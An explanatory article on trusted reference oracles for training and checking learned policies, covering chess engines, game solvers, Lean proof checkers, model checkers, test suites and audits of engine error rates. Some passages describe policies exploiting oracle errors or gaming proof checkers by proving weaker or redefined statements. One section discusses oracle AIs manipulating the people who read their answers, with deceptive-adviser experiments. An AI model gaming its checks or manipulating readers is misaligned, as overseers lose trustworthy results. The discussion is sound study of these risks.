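# Trusted reference oracles for supervising learned policies

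## What a reference oracle is and what it is used for

A reference oracle is a fixed system whose answers people take as the standard when they train or check a learned policy. A learned policy is a trained model, usually a neural network, that picks an action or answer for each situation. Chess engines, exact solvers for simpler games, proof checkers and software test suites can serve as reference oracles. They differ considerably in reliability, but people use them in basically the same way, and chess is the clearest example.

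Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, collected the positions from 10 million online games and used Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, to estimate the chance of winning for every legal move in each position. They trained a network to predict that estimate from the position and the move alone. The network scores every legal move and plays the one with the highest score, without explicit search through future moves. It reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess.

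In this example, the position is the *state* and a legal move is an *action*. Stockfish's estimate for a move is an *action-value*, the expected result of taking that action in that state and playing well afterwards. If Q(s, a) is the action-value of action a in state s, a policy can pick the action with the largest Q(s, a). Stockfish's estimate is also a *label*, the answer attached to a training example and treated as correct. Training a policy to reproduce the decisions of a stronger system is *imitation*. Its simplest form, *behavioural cloning*, trains the policy to copy the oracle's chosen actions on a fixed set of states, without using the scores. *Distillation* is the broader term for training one model to reproduce any kind of output from another system.

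*Reinforcement learning* can work without labels. The policy makes its own attempts, and each attempt receives a *reward*, a number that grades the attempt but doesn't give the right answer as a label would. Training then shifts the policy towards the actions that received higher rewards.

### Labels, rewards and examinations

An oracle can supply labels before training, rewards during training, and an answer key for testing the finished policy. *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (Tang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used an oracle in all three ways with a small language model that could initially solve almost no chess puzzles. Stockfish first computed the best line of play for each training puzzle, and a larger language model wrote that line up as a short piece of reasoning for the small model to imitate. This raised accuracy to 40.9%. The small model then attempted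 new puzzles and earned a reward only when its final move matched the engine's, which raised accuracy to 48.1%. The test set contained 900 puzzles, each with a single best move as the answer. The order of the training stages mattered because a model that never solves a puzzle never earns a reward, so reinforcement learning can't improve it.

An oracle that gives labels has to produce its own answers, but one that gives rewards or examines a policy only has to check answers produced by something else. A *verifier*, such as a proof checker that accepts or rejects a proof, is enough for that. (Training a model on its own attempts, with a verifier's output as the reward, is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR.) Speed also matters more for rewards than for labels. The labels for Ruoss and colleagues' chess network represent about 8,864 days of Stockfish's time if the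 evaluations run one after another, but that work can be split across many machines and happens only once. Rewards have to be computed for every new attempt, so a slow oracle holds up training.

An oracle used as an examiner can expose faults in a policy that gets good results. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained programs to play Connect Four and Chomp in the style of AlphaZero, a system that learns board games by playing against itself. In Chomp, players take turns removing blocks of squares from a grid, and whoever takes the poisoned corner loses. Both games have exact solvers, programs that compute the provably best action in every situation they cover. The Connect Four program played strongly, but its *oracle-match rate*, the share of its moves that were among those the solver rated best, was only 78.5% over 60 games. Every game included at least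 one mismatch. The solver gives quicker wins higher scores, so some of the mismatches may be moves that still win, but more slowly. In a sample game, however, the position also swung between won, drawn and lost.

When Kong and colleagues added the solver's best moves as an extra training target, the oracle-match rate in full games on a 10-by-11 Chomp board rose from 47.4% to 100%. On positions reached by random moves, it was lower, at 29 out of 35. A test covers only the situations it samples, and Tang and colleagues' puzzle solver is a more extreme example of this. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) tested it in 32 full games against eight engines of varying strength, and it lost all of them.

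Using the same oracle to train and evaluate a policy is also a problem, unless the oracle is an exact solver. If an engine misjudges certain positions, the policy will learn the same errors, and the engine will then score them as correct play.

### What "fixed" and "trusted" add

A fixed oracle, such as a solver, gives the same answer to the same question throughout training, whatever the learner gets wrong, so scores from different stages remain comparable. AlphaZero-style self-play lacks this stability because it takes its training targets from the program's own search, so a wrong evaluation affects the games that the program learns from later. Kong and colleagues saw their training losses fall quickly and then oscillate. They suggest that this happened because the targets were changing along with the network, though loss curves alone can't prove it.

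The oracle can be a trained network, provided its training has stopped. *Revisiting Distribution Matching for State-to-Vision Policy Distillation in Laparoscopic Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a simulation study of surgical robots, trained one network by reinforcement learning, froze it, and then used it to supervise a second.

Everything that affects an oracle's answers has to stay fixed, including its settings, because the same engine with different settings is a different oracle for training purposes. Ruoss and colleagues gave Stockfish 50 milliseconds for each legal move, and it played at a rating of 2713 against other programs on Lichess. When it had roughly the same total time in a single block of 1.5 seconds per position, it played at 2940.

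A frozen oracle can still be wrong, and it repeats its mistakes as reliably as its good answers. A learner can absorb these mistakes or, where they affect the reward, exploit them. Trusting the oracle therefore requires separate evidence. This can be a proof, as with a Connect Four solver, or a track record, as with a chess engine that has beaten the best humans for years. If neither exists, people can audit the oracle by checking a sample of its answers and counting the errors.

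Bhaskar and colleagues hold that engine evaluations "can be treated as oracle" once the engine has searched enough, a judgement based on the engine's track record. Kong and colleagues distinguish superhuman play, meaning better results than those of humans or strong programs, from perfect play, meaning an optimal move from every legal position. A track record can support a claim of superhuman play, but no number of wins establishes that play is perfect.

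### Why train a policy when an oracle exists

If a good oracle is available, why train a usually weaker system to stand in for it? Ruoss and colleagues write that their method needs a strong oracle and is unlikely to do much better than that oracle.

The most common reason to train a network to imitate a reference oracle is speed. *Model predictive control* steers a machine by solving an optimisation problem at every step. For fast-moving systems, this computation often takes orders of magnitude longer than the interval between commands, according to *An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation* (2026). Engineers therefore run the optimiser in advance, record its commands, and train a small network to imitate them. The survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) adds that the network's running time is constant, which is useful when a controller must issue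 each command by a deadline.

The same trade-off appears in solvers for integer programs, which are optimisation problems whose variables must be whole numbers. These solvers repeatedly split a problem into smaller ones, and a good rule for choosing the split can take a lot of computation. *Speeding Up Mixed-Integer Programming Solvers with Sparse Learning for Branching* (2026) describes how Gasse and colleagues trained a network in 2019 to imitate such a rule. Their version, run on a graphics processor, outperformed the default settings of SCIP, a standard solver.

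Learned policies aren't automatically fast, though. Ruoss and colleagues call their chess networks impractically slow and expect them to do badly in computer tournaments that limit computation. An oracle that is too slow to deploy is also slow to produce training data, which is a serious constraint in the control work.

A policy may also have to work with less information than the oracle. A simulator provides the exact position of every object and the force at every point of contact, while a physical robot relies on cameras and touch sensors. Roboticists call the extra variables *privileged information*. *PTLD* (2026), a paper on dexterous robot hands, describes an "oracle policy" that may "cheat" by using the simulator's full state. A second policy learns to imitate it from a history of sensor readings. In the surgical study, the first network received the coordinates and orientations of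 needles and gauze, and the second received camera images and the position of the gripper.

The oracle in these cases is useless outside the simulator, so only the second policy, the student, can perform the task there. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) therefore requires the student, not the teacher, to pass the final evaluation. It also warns that exact imitation may be impossible where the teacher relies on information missing from the student's observations.

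There is more disagreement about whether a policy can go beyond the oracle's range. In *Heuristics for covering the timeline in temporal graphs*, Dondi, Mateiu and Popa (2026) started from logs of timed contacts between people. The task was to choose a few periods of activity for each person, as short as possible in total, so that every contact falls in an active period of at least one of the two people. Their network learned from an exact solver's answers where the solver finished in time, and from the best available rule of thumb where it did not. A conventional algorithm then turned the network's predictions into valid solutions.

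On 200 small test problems, the method's solutions were on average about 13% worse than the proven optimum. The method still worked on problems with up to 5,000 people, 25 times the size of the largest training problem, where the exact solver could no longer find good solutions within two minutes. On two real contact networks, its advantage over older methods was smaller and depended on the network.

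By contrast, Davidovitch, Meirom and colleagues (2026), in *Size Generalization for Diffusion Routing Solvers*, report that route-planning models trained on optimal solutions to small problems do poorly on large ones. They addressed this by training the models further on large problems and rewarding shorter routes. Finding the shortest route through 10,000 points takes a great deal of computation, but measuring the length of a given route takes very little, so a simple scorer could replace the solver at sizes where the solver was impractical. We therefore need to test for wider range in each domain. Dondi and colleagues did find it, but they were comparing against a solver that had run out of time, and a policy can't improve on a proven optimum.

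The last reason for training a policy is explanation. An engine returns moves and numbers, which are not much help to a learner. Bhaskar and colleagues built QUEEN, a language model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) that draws on the internal representations of a chess network and explains its moves in writing. Over seven rounds of training, the model wrote analyses of positions, and the team used Stockfish's evaluations to discard those that led to worse moves. The model's rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to the median grandmaster's rating of 2730 on Lichess.

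QUEEN scored 2.76 out of 5 for its use of chess concepts in prose, against 3.61 for the much larger model GPT-5.6-Sol. The gap calls for some caution because GPT-5.6-Sol was also the judge. But it fits how QUEEN was trained, since Stockfish could check the moves in an explanation and nothing comparably reliable checked the sentences around them.

### The other meaning of "oracle"

In AI safety, "oracle" usually has a different meaning. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) defines an Oracle AI as a system that only answers questions, and notes that the term has traditionally referred to fully general systems. An AI is confined to this role because nobody yet has grounds to trust it. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) points out that even perfect confinement leaves some risk, because the answers affect the world and the AI could use them to manipulate the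 people who read them.

That paper offers two designs in response. Operators would shut down a "counterfactual" oracle before anyone read its answers, which would remove its motive to manipulate people. A "low-bandwidth" oracle could only choose from a limited set of answers that people already believe to be safe. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) considers a similar proposal, the "Scientist AI" of Bengio and colleagues, which would form theories and answer questions without having goals of its own. One of the objections the paper lists is that a prediction can change the outcome it was meant to predict.

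A reference oracle's answers are trusted as the standard for checking a policy, whereas people using a safety oracle must decide whether to believe a system more capable than they are. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes studying this problem with chess advisers. A player would get advice from a much stronger program, chosen at random to be either one trained to help the player win or one trained to make the player lose. The player would know the odds but not which type was advising them, and the odds would be bad enough that ignoring all advice would be better than following all of it. A key measurement would be how likely a friendly adviser has to be before the player listens at all.

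*Deception Chess*, an online account, describes a similar single game in which a player had three human advisers, two of them dishonest. The player beat the computer opponent but assigned a 70% probability to one of the dishonest advisers being honest. At move 21, that adviser had talked the player out of a queen move that the honest adviser supported. The dishonest adviser claimed that the queen would get trapped, believing this danger was made up. The participants checked the position with an engine after the game and found that the danger was real.

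## What different oracles can guarantee

An oracle's approval may rest on a complete analysis of a game or on a few dozen tested examples. Training uses both in the same way, so whoever picks the oracle has to know what its approval guarantees.

### Exact solvers and tablebases

Many exact solvers use *retrograde analysis*, which works backwards from finished games, whose results are known. A position one move earlier is a win if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, a draw if no move wins but at least one draws, and a loss if every move leads to a win for the opponent. Repeating this step gives every position its *minimax value*, the result when both sides play perfectly.

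*Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (Böck, 2025) applied these rules to all of Connect Four. Böck's program first worked forwards to find every position that can arise after each number of discs, up to the full board of 42, and then passed the results back from later positions to earlier ones. This took 47 hours on a single processor core and produced an 89.6-gigabyte table. The table holds only wins, draws and losses, so Böck added a search that finds the quickest win. From the empty board, the search took 9.2 seconds and confirmed that the first player wins with the 41st disc after starting in the centre.

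The Connect Four solver that Kong and colleagues used calculates its scores from the number of discs played. On a board of width W and height H with m discs played, a move that wins immediately scores (WH + 1 − m)/2. Any other move scores the negative of the value of the position it leads to, because the opponent moves next. The value of a position is the highest score among its moves, and a full board with no four in a row is worth 0.

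Suppose 39 of the 42 discs are on the board and the second player can complete a line. That move scores (42 + 1 − 39)/2 = 2. Now go back to 38 discs, with the first player to move. A move that leaves the line open scores −2. If another move blocks the line and the remaining discs fill the board without a winner, that move scores 0. The position is therefore a draw, and blocking is the best move. (With an even number of discs, the formula gives a half for an immediate win, which doesn't change the order of the moves.)

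Chomp is structurally simpler because both players always have the same moves available. Its solver gives each position a *Grundy number*, the smallest whole number, counting from 0, that is not the Grundy number of any position one move away. A position with Grundy number 0 is lost for the player to move. From any other position, a winning move is one that leaves the opponent in a position with Grundy number 0.

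A 2-by-2 board is small enough to work through by hand. The poisoned square is at the top left, and each move removes the chosen square and everything below it and to its right. Taking the poisoned square loses at once, so the calculation leaves that move out.

| Squares left (top row, bottom row) | Grundy numbers one move away | Grundy number | Player to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | none | 0 | loses |
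| 2, 0 | 0 | 1 | wins |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | wins |
| 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 | loses |
| 2, 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | wins |

The only winning first move is to take the bottom-right square. If the opponent then takes either of the two remaining safe squares, the first player takes the other and leaves the poisoned one. The number of positions grows exponentially with board size, and Kong and colleagues report that the running time becomes restrictive even when the solver stores earlier results.

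Chess is too large to solve completely, but retrograde analysis can solve positions with few pieces. The free seven-piece tablebase covers about 424 trillion positions in 18.4 terabytes and took five months to generate, according to revoof's Lichess announcement, *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) used a six-piece tablebase to find mistakes in human games. They counted a move as an error only if it worsened the minimax value, for example by turning a win into a draw.

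A tablebase can guarantee that a move preserves the result under perfect play, but not that it is the quickest way to win or the best choice against a fallible opponent. The seven-piece tables are designed to find the fastest winning capture, pawn move or checkmate, which protects the win from chess's 50-move drawing rule but can delay the mate. Anderson and colleagues describe two drawing moves that have the same minimax value, although one sets the opponent much harder problems.

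The guarantee also depends on which positions the solver covers. *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) distinguishes three levels of solution. A weak solution guarantees best play only from the starting position, a semi-strong solution covers the positions that can arise while at least one player plays perfectly, and a strong solution covers every position the rules allow. A policy trained by self-play needs a strong solution, because both sides make mistakes and soon reach positions that a semi-strong solution doesn't cover.

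Finally, the values are exact only if the solver's code is correct. Böck compared his position counts with published ones, and they agreed. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) instead wrote the retrograde analysis for its tables of two chess endgames from scratch, so that the oracle shared no code or data with the network it was used to evaluate.

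### Proof checkers

A proof checker can settle claims about infinitely many cases, which no table can list. Someone writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, and the checker checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and a fixed set of axioms. Lean is the most popular such system among mathematicians, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). A small program inside Lean, the *kernel*, makes the final check.

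If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms. These are about as strong as standard set theory plus the assumption that infinitely many sets of a certain enormous size exist. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) proves that the two systems have exactly the same theorems in second-order arithmetic, a language for statements about whole numbers and sets of them. So anyone who accepts set theory with that assumption must also accept what Lean proves in this language.

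The kernel itself can contain bugs. AI models became very good at finding them in 2026, and *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike of discoveries in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Lean's developers encouraged people to write more independent checkers, since two programs are unlikely to share a bug, and there were 36 by December. Breitner also wrote a checker, con-leche, with a formal proof of its correctness. Mathematicians used it to check an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November, just after he finished the checker. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

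A policy can also cheat without a kernel bug, by proving a statement that only resembles the conjecture or by redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave AI models 68 unsolved conjectures from the collection of problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. To prevent such cheating, their checking program, Comparator, requires the statement and every definition behind it to match a trusted copy. It allows only Lean's three standard axioms and replays the whole proof through the kernel in a clean environment. Users still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the *sandbox*, the sealed-off environment in which the check runs.

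None of these precautions can show that the formal statement means what its author intended. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. Lean accepts this as well-formed, but its natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This error is harmless because the statement is false, so nobody can prove it. An error that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because Lean will then accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

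Just reading the statement can take a lot of work. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. A reader needs about 5,600 lines of definitions to understand what the theorem states. The Xena Project post argues that the strongest evidence for these definitions is that Axiom's system proved the theorem with them. Presumably a wrong definition would have made the classification false. That argument is much weaker for a theorem that would still be true if its definitions changed slightly.

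A case from October 2026 shows how a checked statement can differ from the announced one. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding a setting of n on-off switches that satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three switches. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts, and the hypothesis was that any algorithm's running time must also grow exponentially with n. AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it by finding faster algorithms, and both companies published Lean proofs. OpenAI's paper gives a running time of 2^O(n log log n/√log n), but Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Lean file proves a slightly slower one, with (log log n)² in place of log log n.

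Either bound refutes the hypothesis. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, a note from the day after the announcement, Szeider checked the Lean statement and found it correct for the slower bound. He also calculated that the algorithm behind the paper's main bound amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store an input that large. The theorem is about what happens as n grows without limit, so Lean's acceptance of the proof is not evidence that the algorithm is useful in practice.

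The Lean proofs also differed from the papers in how they measured time. Both proofs used a theoretical machine, while the papers used a model of an ordinary computer. According to Novaknown, the independent researcher Carlos Toledo reported machine-checked work in November that connected the two, although some of the connecting steps remain in prose. Anthropic had AI models compare its Lean proof with its printed one, and that comparison is only as reliable as those models, even if the kernel is sound.

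It is hard to say how often formal statements miss their target, because the counts made so far measure different things:

- Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, Xena Project counts about 38, or 13%, where the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. This is a rate of incomplete coverage, and OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem.
- Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* is a website's audit of the 26 Lean files behind its own pages. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, yet thirteen statements on the pages claimed more than the files prove.
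- Adamczewski and Bloom discuss an earlier project in which an AI agent resolved nine formal statements taken from seven Erdős problems. Those results unambiguously settled only four of the seven. In one of the other cases, the agent disproved the conjecture under one reading of the word "density" and proved it under another.

A real rate of mistranslation would require a random sample of formal statements and an expert to compare each one with its source.

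A valid formal proof also doesn't show that the written proof beside it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI translator can change an argument until Lean accepts it. They report a mismatch of this kind between the written and formal versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether a given program will ever stop), which no algorithm can solve. So no translator can be guaranteed to be faithful, though one could still be right most of the time.

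The mismatch matters little for training if people write and check the formal statement in advance and the policy supplies only the proof. The risk is greater when the policy also writes the statement, because it can then gain approval by proving an easier one.

A rejection from a proof checker establishes much less than an acceptance. The theorem may still be true, and the idea behind the proof may be right. Adamczewski and Bloom note that a model can find a correct argument but fail to formalise it, often because Lean's library lacks a standard result that the argument needs.

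### Model checkers

A *model checker* takes a formal description of a system and calculates whether the system meets a requirement, or how likely it is to do so. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) formally describes seven small environments, including a trading task and a reservoir. Each description lists a finite set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability of every possible next state. For each state, the model checker Storm then computed the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal, both overall and after taking each available action. The probabilities for each action are exact action-values, like those in a solved game but with chance included.

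Gross and Spieker used these values to grade language models on questions such as which action is best or whether a state is a dead end. The strongest model passed 85% of the tests. The smallest passed 43%, below the 51% for random answers.

A model checker's guarantee covers the description of the environment, not the environment. In one of Gross and Spieker's examples, a move on a slippery grid reaches the intended square with probability 0.8. If the goal is two such moves away and any slip ends the attempt, the model checker will correctly give a success probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. But if the real floor is more slippery and each move succeeds with probability 0.7, the true figure is 0.49. Running the model checker again can't reveal the mistake, because the mistake is in the probability someone entered. Board games avoid this problem because their rules are the whole environment,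 so a solver with the right rules has a perfect model.

Gross and Spieker suggest that their scores also indicate how far to trust the same language models where no formal model exists. This extrapolates from seven small environments, and they acknowledge that the results may not transfer to larger tasks. They also caution that a language model that names the best action in the tested states might still fail to reach the goal if it acted as the policy.

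### Test suites

A test suite runs a program on selected inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. A pass shows that the program was right on those inputs. Trying every input is rarely possible. A function of two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ inputs, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion tests a second. When there are few enough inputs to try them all, as with a small chess endgame, testing amounts to a proof.

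Tests are better suited to showing that a program is wrong, and proof checkers to showing that it is correct. A failed test proves that a program is wrong if the expected output was right, but a passed test doesn't show whether the program works on untested inputs.

Random sampling gives a statistical guarantee about those untested inputs. If a program fails on a fraction p of all inputs, it passes n randomly drawn tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. After 300 passes and no failures, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. The calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of the inputs the program will receive in use. It no longer holds once a policy has trained on the same tests, because training favours programs that pass those tests, regardless of how they perform on other inputs.

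Testers can instead pick the inputs most likely to expose a fault, but they then lose the statistical guarantee. The gain may be small. Gross and Spieker ranked their test cases by expected difficulty and compared them with randomly selected cases 220 times. The ranked cases were harder in 75 comparisons and easier in 61.

Similar limits apply to verifiers written by hand for a single problem. Adamczewski and Bloom describe HorizonMath, a benchmark of open problems that accepts some proposed formulas if they match a reference number to high precision. Its creators regard the accepted formulas as conjectures until someone proves them. Another benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, dropped two problems in July 2026 because their verifiers were not reliable enough at recognising correct solutions.

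### Engines and learned models

How far we can trust a chess engine's evaluation depends on how often the engine is wrong in similar positions. Anderson and colleagues point out that engines can't guarantee the best move in most positions. An engine may also rank one move above another when both lead to the same result, so the lower-ranked move is not necessarily a mistake. Stockfish can look up tablebase results while it searches, which makes those parts of its analysis exact, but in most positions the final evaluation still includes estimates.

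A trained network used as an oracle has the same status. It is likely to make more errors on inputs unlike its training data, so an error rate measured on familiar inputs may understate the rate on unfamiliar ones.

Oracles also vary widely in how much computation a query takes. At the high end, Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, and according to the Xena Project post, it compiled only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

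| Oracle | What a "yes" establishes | Precondition | Cost per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solver or tablebase | The move preserves the best result available under perfect play | Correct code and rules, and a position that the solver covers | A lookup if a table exists, otherwise a search (128 seconds for the empty Connect Four board without Böck's table) |
| Proof checker | The formal statement follows from the axioms | A sound checker, and a statement that expresses the intended claim | Depends on the proof's length, up to a 96-core machine for Fermat's Last Theorem |
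| Model checker | The result or probability is exact for the model | A finite model that matches the environment | One computation per environment, then a lookup |
| Test suite | The program was right on the inputs tried | Correct expected outputs | One run of the program per test |
| Engine | The move is probably good | A known error rate on similar positions | Set by the user, such as the 50 milliseconds per legal move that Ruoss and colleagues allowed |
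| Frozen learned model | The answer is probably right | A known error rate on similar inputs | Typically one run of the network |

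## Measuring how often the oracle is wrong

Chess engines and frozen networks are not proven correct, so someone has to check how often they are wrong. A strong reputation is a poor substitute for checking. In 2002 Romein and Bal solved awari, a board game in which players move seeds between pits, and compared two of the best programs with perfect play. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) reports that people had assumed both programs were almost perfect, but the programs chose a correct move in only 82% and 87% of cases.

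### How to run an audit

An *audit* compares the oracle with a more reliable reference on questions that both can answer. For a chess engine, the reference can be a tablebase. The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the oracle's version, network, settings and amount of search, and keep them the same in training.
2. Define a mistake. The usual rule is the one Anderson and colleagues applied to human games, which counts only moves that worsen the minimax value.
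3. Choose the positions. Leave out those where every move leads to the same result, because no mistake is possible there. Test all the others or a random sample of them.
4. Count the mistakes separately for different kinds of position, such as wins and draws.
5. Repeat the count with different amounts of search.

If the oracle makes k mistakes on a random sample of n positions, its estimated error rate is p = k/n, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With 100 mistakes in 10,000 positions, the estimate is 1% and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8% to 1.2%.

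This range allows for chance in the sampling, but not for differences between the sampled positions and those the oracle will label. In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller tested Stockfish without search on endings with a queen against a rook. It made a mistake in 0.96% of the won positions and 9.6% of the drawn ones. Only about 5% of the positions were draws, so the overall error rate was 1.4%. If half of the training positions were draws, the rate would be 5.3%. An auditor who counts errors separately for each kind of position can calculate the overall rate for any mix by multiplying each kind's error rate by its share and adding the results.

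### Strong engines against perfect play

Researchers at the University of Alberta have run several audits of this kind, including one of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. For each position, Leela's network estimates the game's result and gives every move a probability that indicates how promising the move looks. A search then explores possible continuations, one *simulation* at a time, and uses the network to evaluate the positions it reaches.

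Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, compared Leela's moves with tablebases in nine types of ending with three or four pieces. They tested every legal position where a mistake was possible, counting mirror images once. They used a strong network, rated 3062, and an early one from the same series, rated 1717. The table shows the mistakes in the 20.6 million four-piece positions.

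| Network | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2,061,880 (10.0%) | 171,936 (0.83%) |
| Strong | 47,581 (0.23%) | 714 (0.0035%) |

Search reduced the weak network's mistakes by a factor of 12 and the strong network's by a factor of 67. The weak network with search still made more mistakes than the strong network without it, so search did not make up for poor training. The strong network with search made no mistakes in the three-piece endings and about one mistake per 29,000 four-piece positions.

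More than half of those last mistakes came from endings with one pawn on each side, and none came from the 2.4 million positions with one rook on each side. Haque and colleagues also grouped positions by *decision depth*, a measure of how far ahead the consequences of a choice lie. For a won position, this is the number of moves to checkmate. For a drawn position, it is the length of the longest checkmate that a losing move would allow. In queen-against-rook endings, search corrected every mistake at shallow depths but left some deeper ones. Without search, the network had higher error rates at depths where there are few positions. Perhaps too few of them came up in training, but the team did not count how many did.

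Sadmine and colleagues tested Leela and Stockfish on three- and four-piece endings and on a 1% sample of positions from six five-piece endings. Without search, Stockfish made a mistake in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones. Leela's rates were 1.32% and 1.07%.

These averages hide large differences. Leela did better in most of the four-piece endings and Stockfish in most of the five-piece ones. In drawn positions with a queen and rook against a pawn, Leela's error rate was 3.4% and Stockfish's was 0.5%. In won positions of the same ending, the pawn was under attack in 87% of the positions Stockfish misplayed, compared with 58% of those it played correctly. An error that recurs in positions with a particular property is a *systematic error*, and an overall error rate doesn't reveal it.

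Sadmine and colleagues then let both engines search up to 400 positions per move in four groups of endings where their results had clearly differed. Both engines made far fewer mistakes, and the gap between them narrowed, though Leela stayed ahead.

An engine's error rate can vary considerably with its configuration. In endings with one queen on each side, Leela's network alone made mistakes in 0.96% of Sadmine and colleagues' positions, but in only 0.15% of those in the earlier study. Different networks and settings probably explain most of the difference. Sadmine and colleagues set both engines to a rating of 2850, the highest available for Stockfish at the time. They used Stockfish 15.1, and the project has since released version 19, so anyone who wants to use a current engine as an oracle should repeat the audit.

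Nobody can build a tablebase for the end of a Go game, because players keep adding stones, whereas chess positions get simpler as pieces leave the board. For their reference, Husna and Müller instead used a solver for a special class of endgame puzzles, in which safe stones divide the board into separate areas. The solver analyses each area by itself, then combines the results to find the best move on the whole board.

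They used it to test KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The 22 original puzzles came from a book on the mathematics of Go, and White wins each by half a point with perfect play. KataGo measures search in *visits*, which are similar to Leela's simulations. With its strong network, it chose a correct move in the following shares of positions:

| Test positions | Without search | With 100 visits |
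|---|---|---|
| 22 original puzzles | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| The same 22, adapted for the solver | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| 126 positions from perfectly played games | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| 371 positions from simplified versions of one puzzle | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The error rate with search ranged from 0.3% to 26%, depending on the test, and none of the tests measured KataGo's error rate in ordinary games. Many of the easier positions had four to ten winning moves, while the puzzles had one or two.

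Small error rates also add up over a game. When KataGo played against the solver from won positions in the third group, it kept the win in only 90.8% of games. If each move has a 98.3% chance of being correct, the chance of six correct moves in a row is 0.983⁶, or about 90%.

A stricter definition of a mistake would give a higher error rate. In 125 of the positions, one move was more valuable than all the others by the solver's measure. KataGo with 100 visits chose a winning move in 97.6% of these positions, but the most valuable move in only 85%. The looser definition is enough if the oracle only has to identify winning moves, but not if it also has to rank them.

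### When more search makes a move worse

More search usually helps, but it can also replace a correct move with a wrong one. Each of Leela's simulations follows the move with the largest Q + U. Q is the average estimated result of the positions the search has reached through that move. U is an exploration bonus that is larger for moves that the network rates highly and that the search has rarely tried.

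Haque and colleagues describe a position in which a pawn move wins and a king move only draws. The network gives the pawn move a slightly higher probability (0.356 against 0.348), so Leela chooses it without search. But the network wrongly estimates a better result after the king move (0.146) than after the pawn move (0.105). Search relies on these estimates, so with up to 1,600 simulations Leela plays the king move. After about 2,200 simulations, the search is deep enough to find the win, and from 2,700 onwards Leela plays the pawn move again. In another position, the network chose a drawing move, and so did the search until about 12,000 simulations.

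Enough search corrected the mistake in these chess examples, but more search did not always help KataGo on the Go puzzles. Husna and Müller doubled the search ten times, from 100 visits to 102,400, and found that the strong network's accuracy rose and then fell. In one puzzle, KataGo found a winning move after about 1,600 visits but switched to a losing move after a longer search. In another, it never settled on the only winning move, even in a search of more than 200,000 visits. It estimated White's chance of winning at below 40%, although White wins with perfect play.

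An auditor therefore has to test the oracle with the amount of search it will use in training, because a good result at 100 visits doesn't guarantee a better one at 10,000.

### Checks without a stronger reference

Nobody knows what perfect play looks like in the opening or middlegame of chess or Go, so we can detect some errors there but can't measure the error rate directly. Haque, Husna and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* that if a program played perfectly, its games against itself would all have the same result. In Go, however, Black and White each win some of these games, so the program must be making mistakes, though the results alone don't show where.

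A more informative check is to ask the oracle the same questions with more computation and count how many answers change. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) used KataGo to calculate a measure of tension during games and repeated the calculation at four levels of search, from 20 to 200 visits. The overall pattern stayed much the same. This supports using KataGo for this measure, but it is little evidence that KataGo judges individual moves correctly, because some of its puzzle mistakes persisted in searches a thousand times larger.

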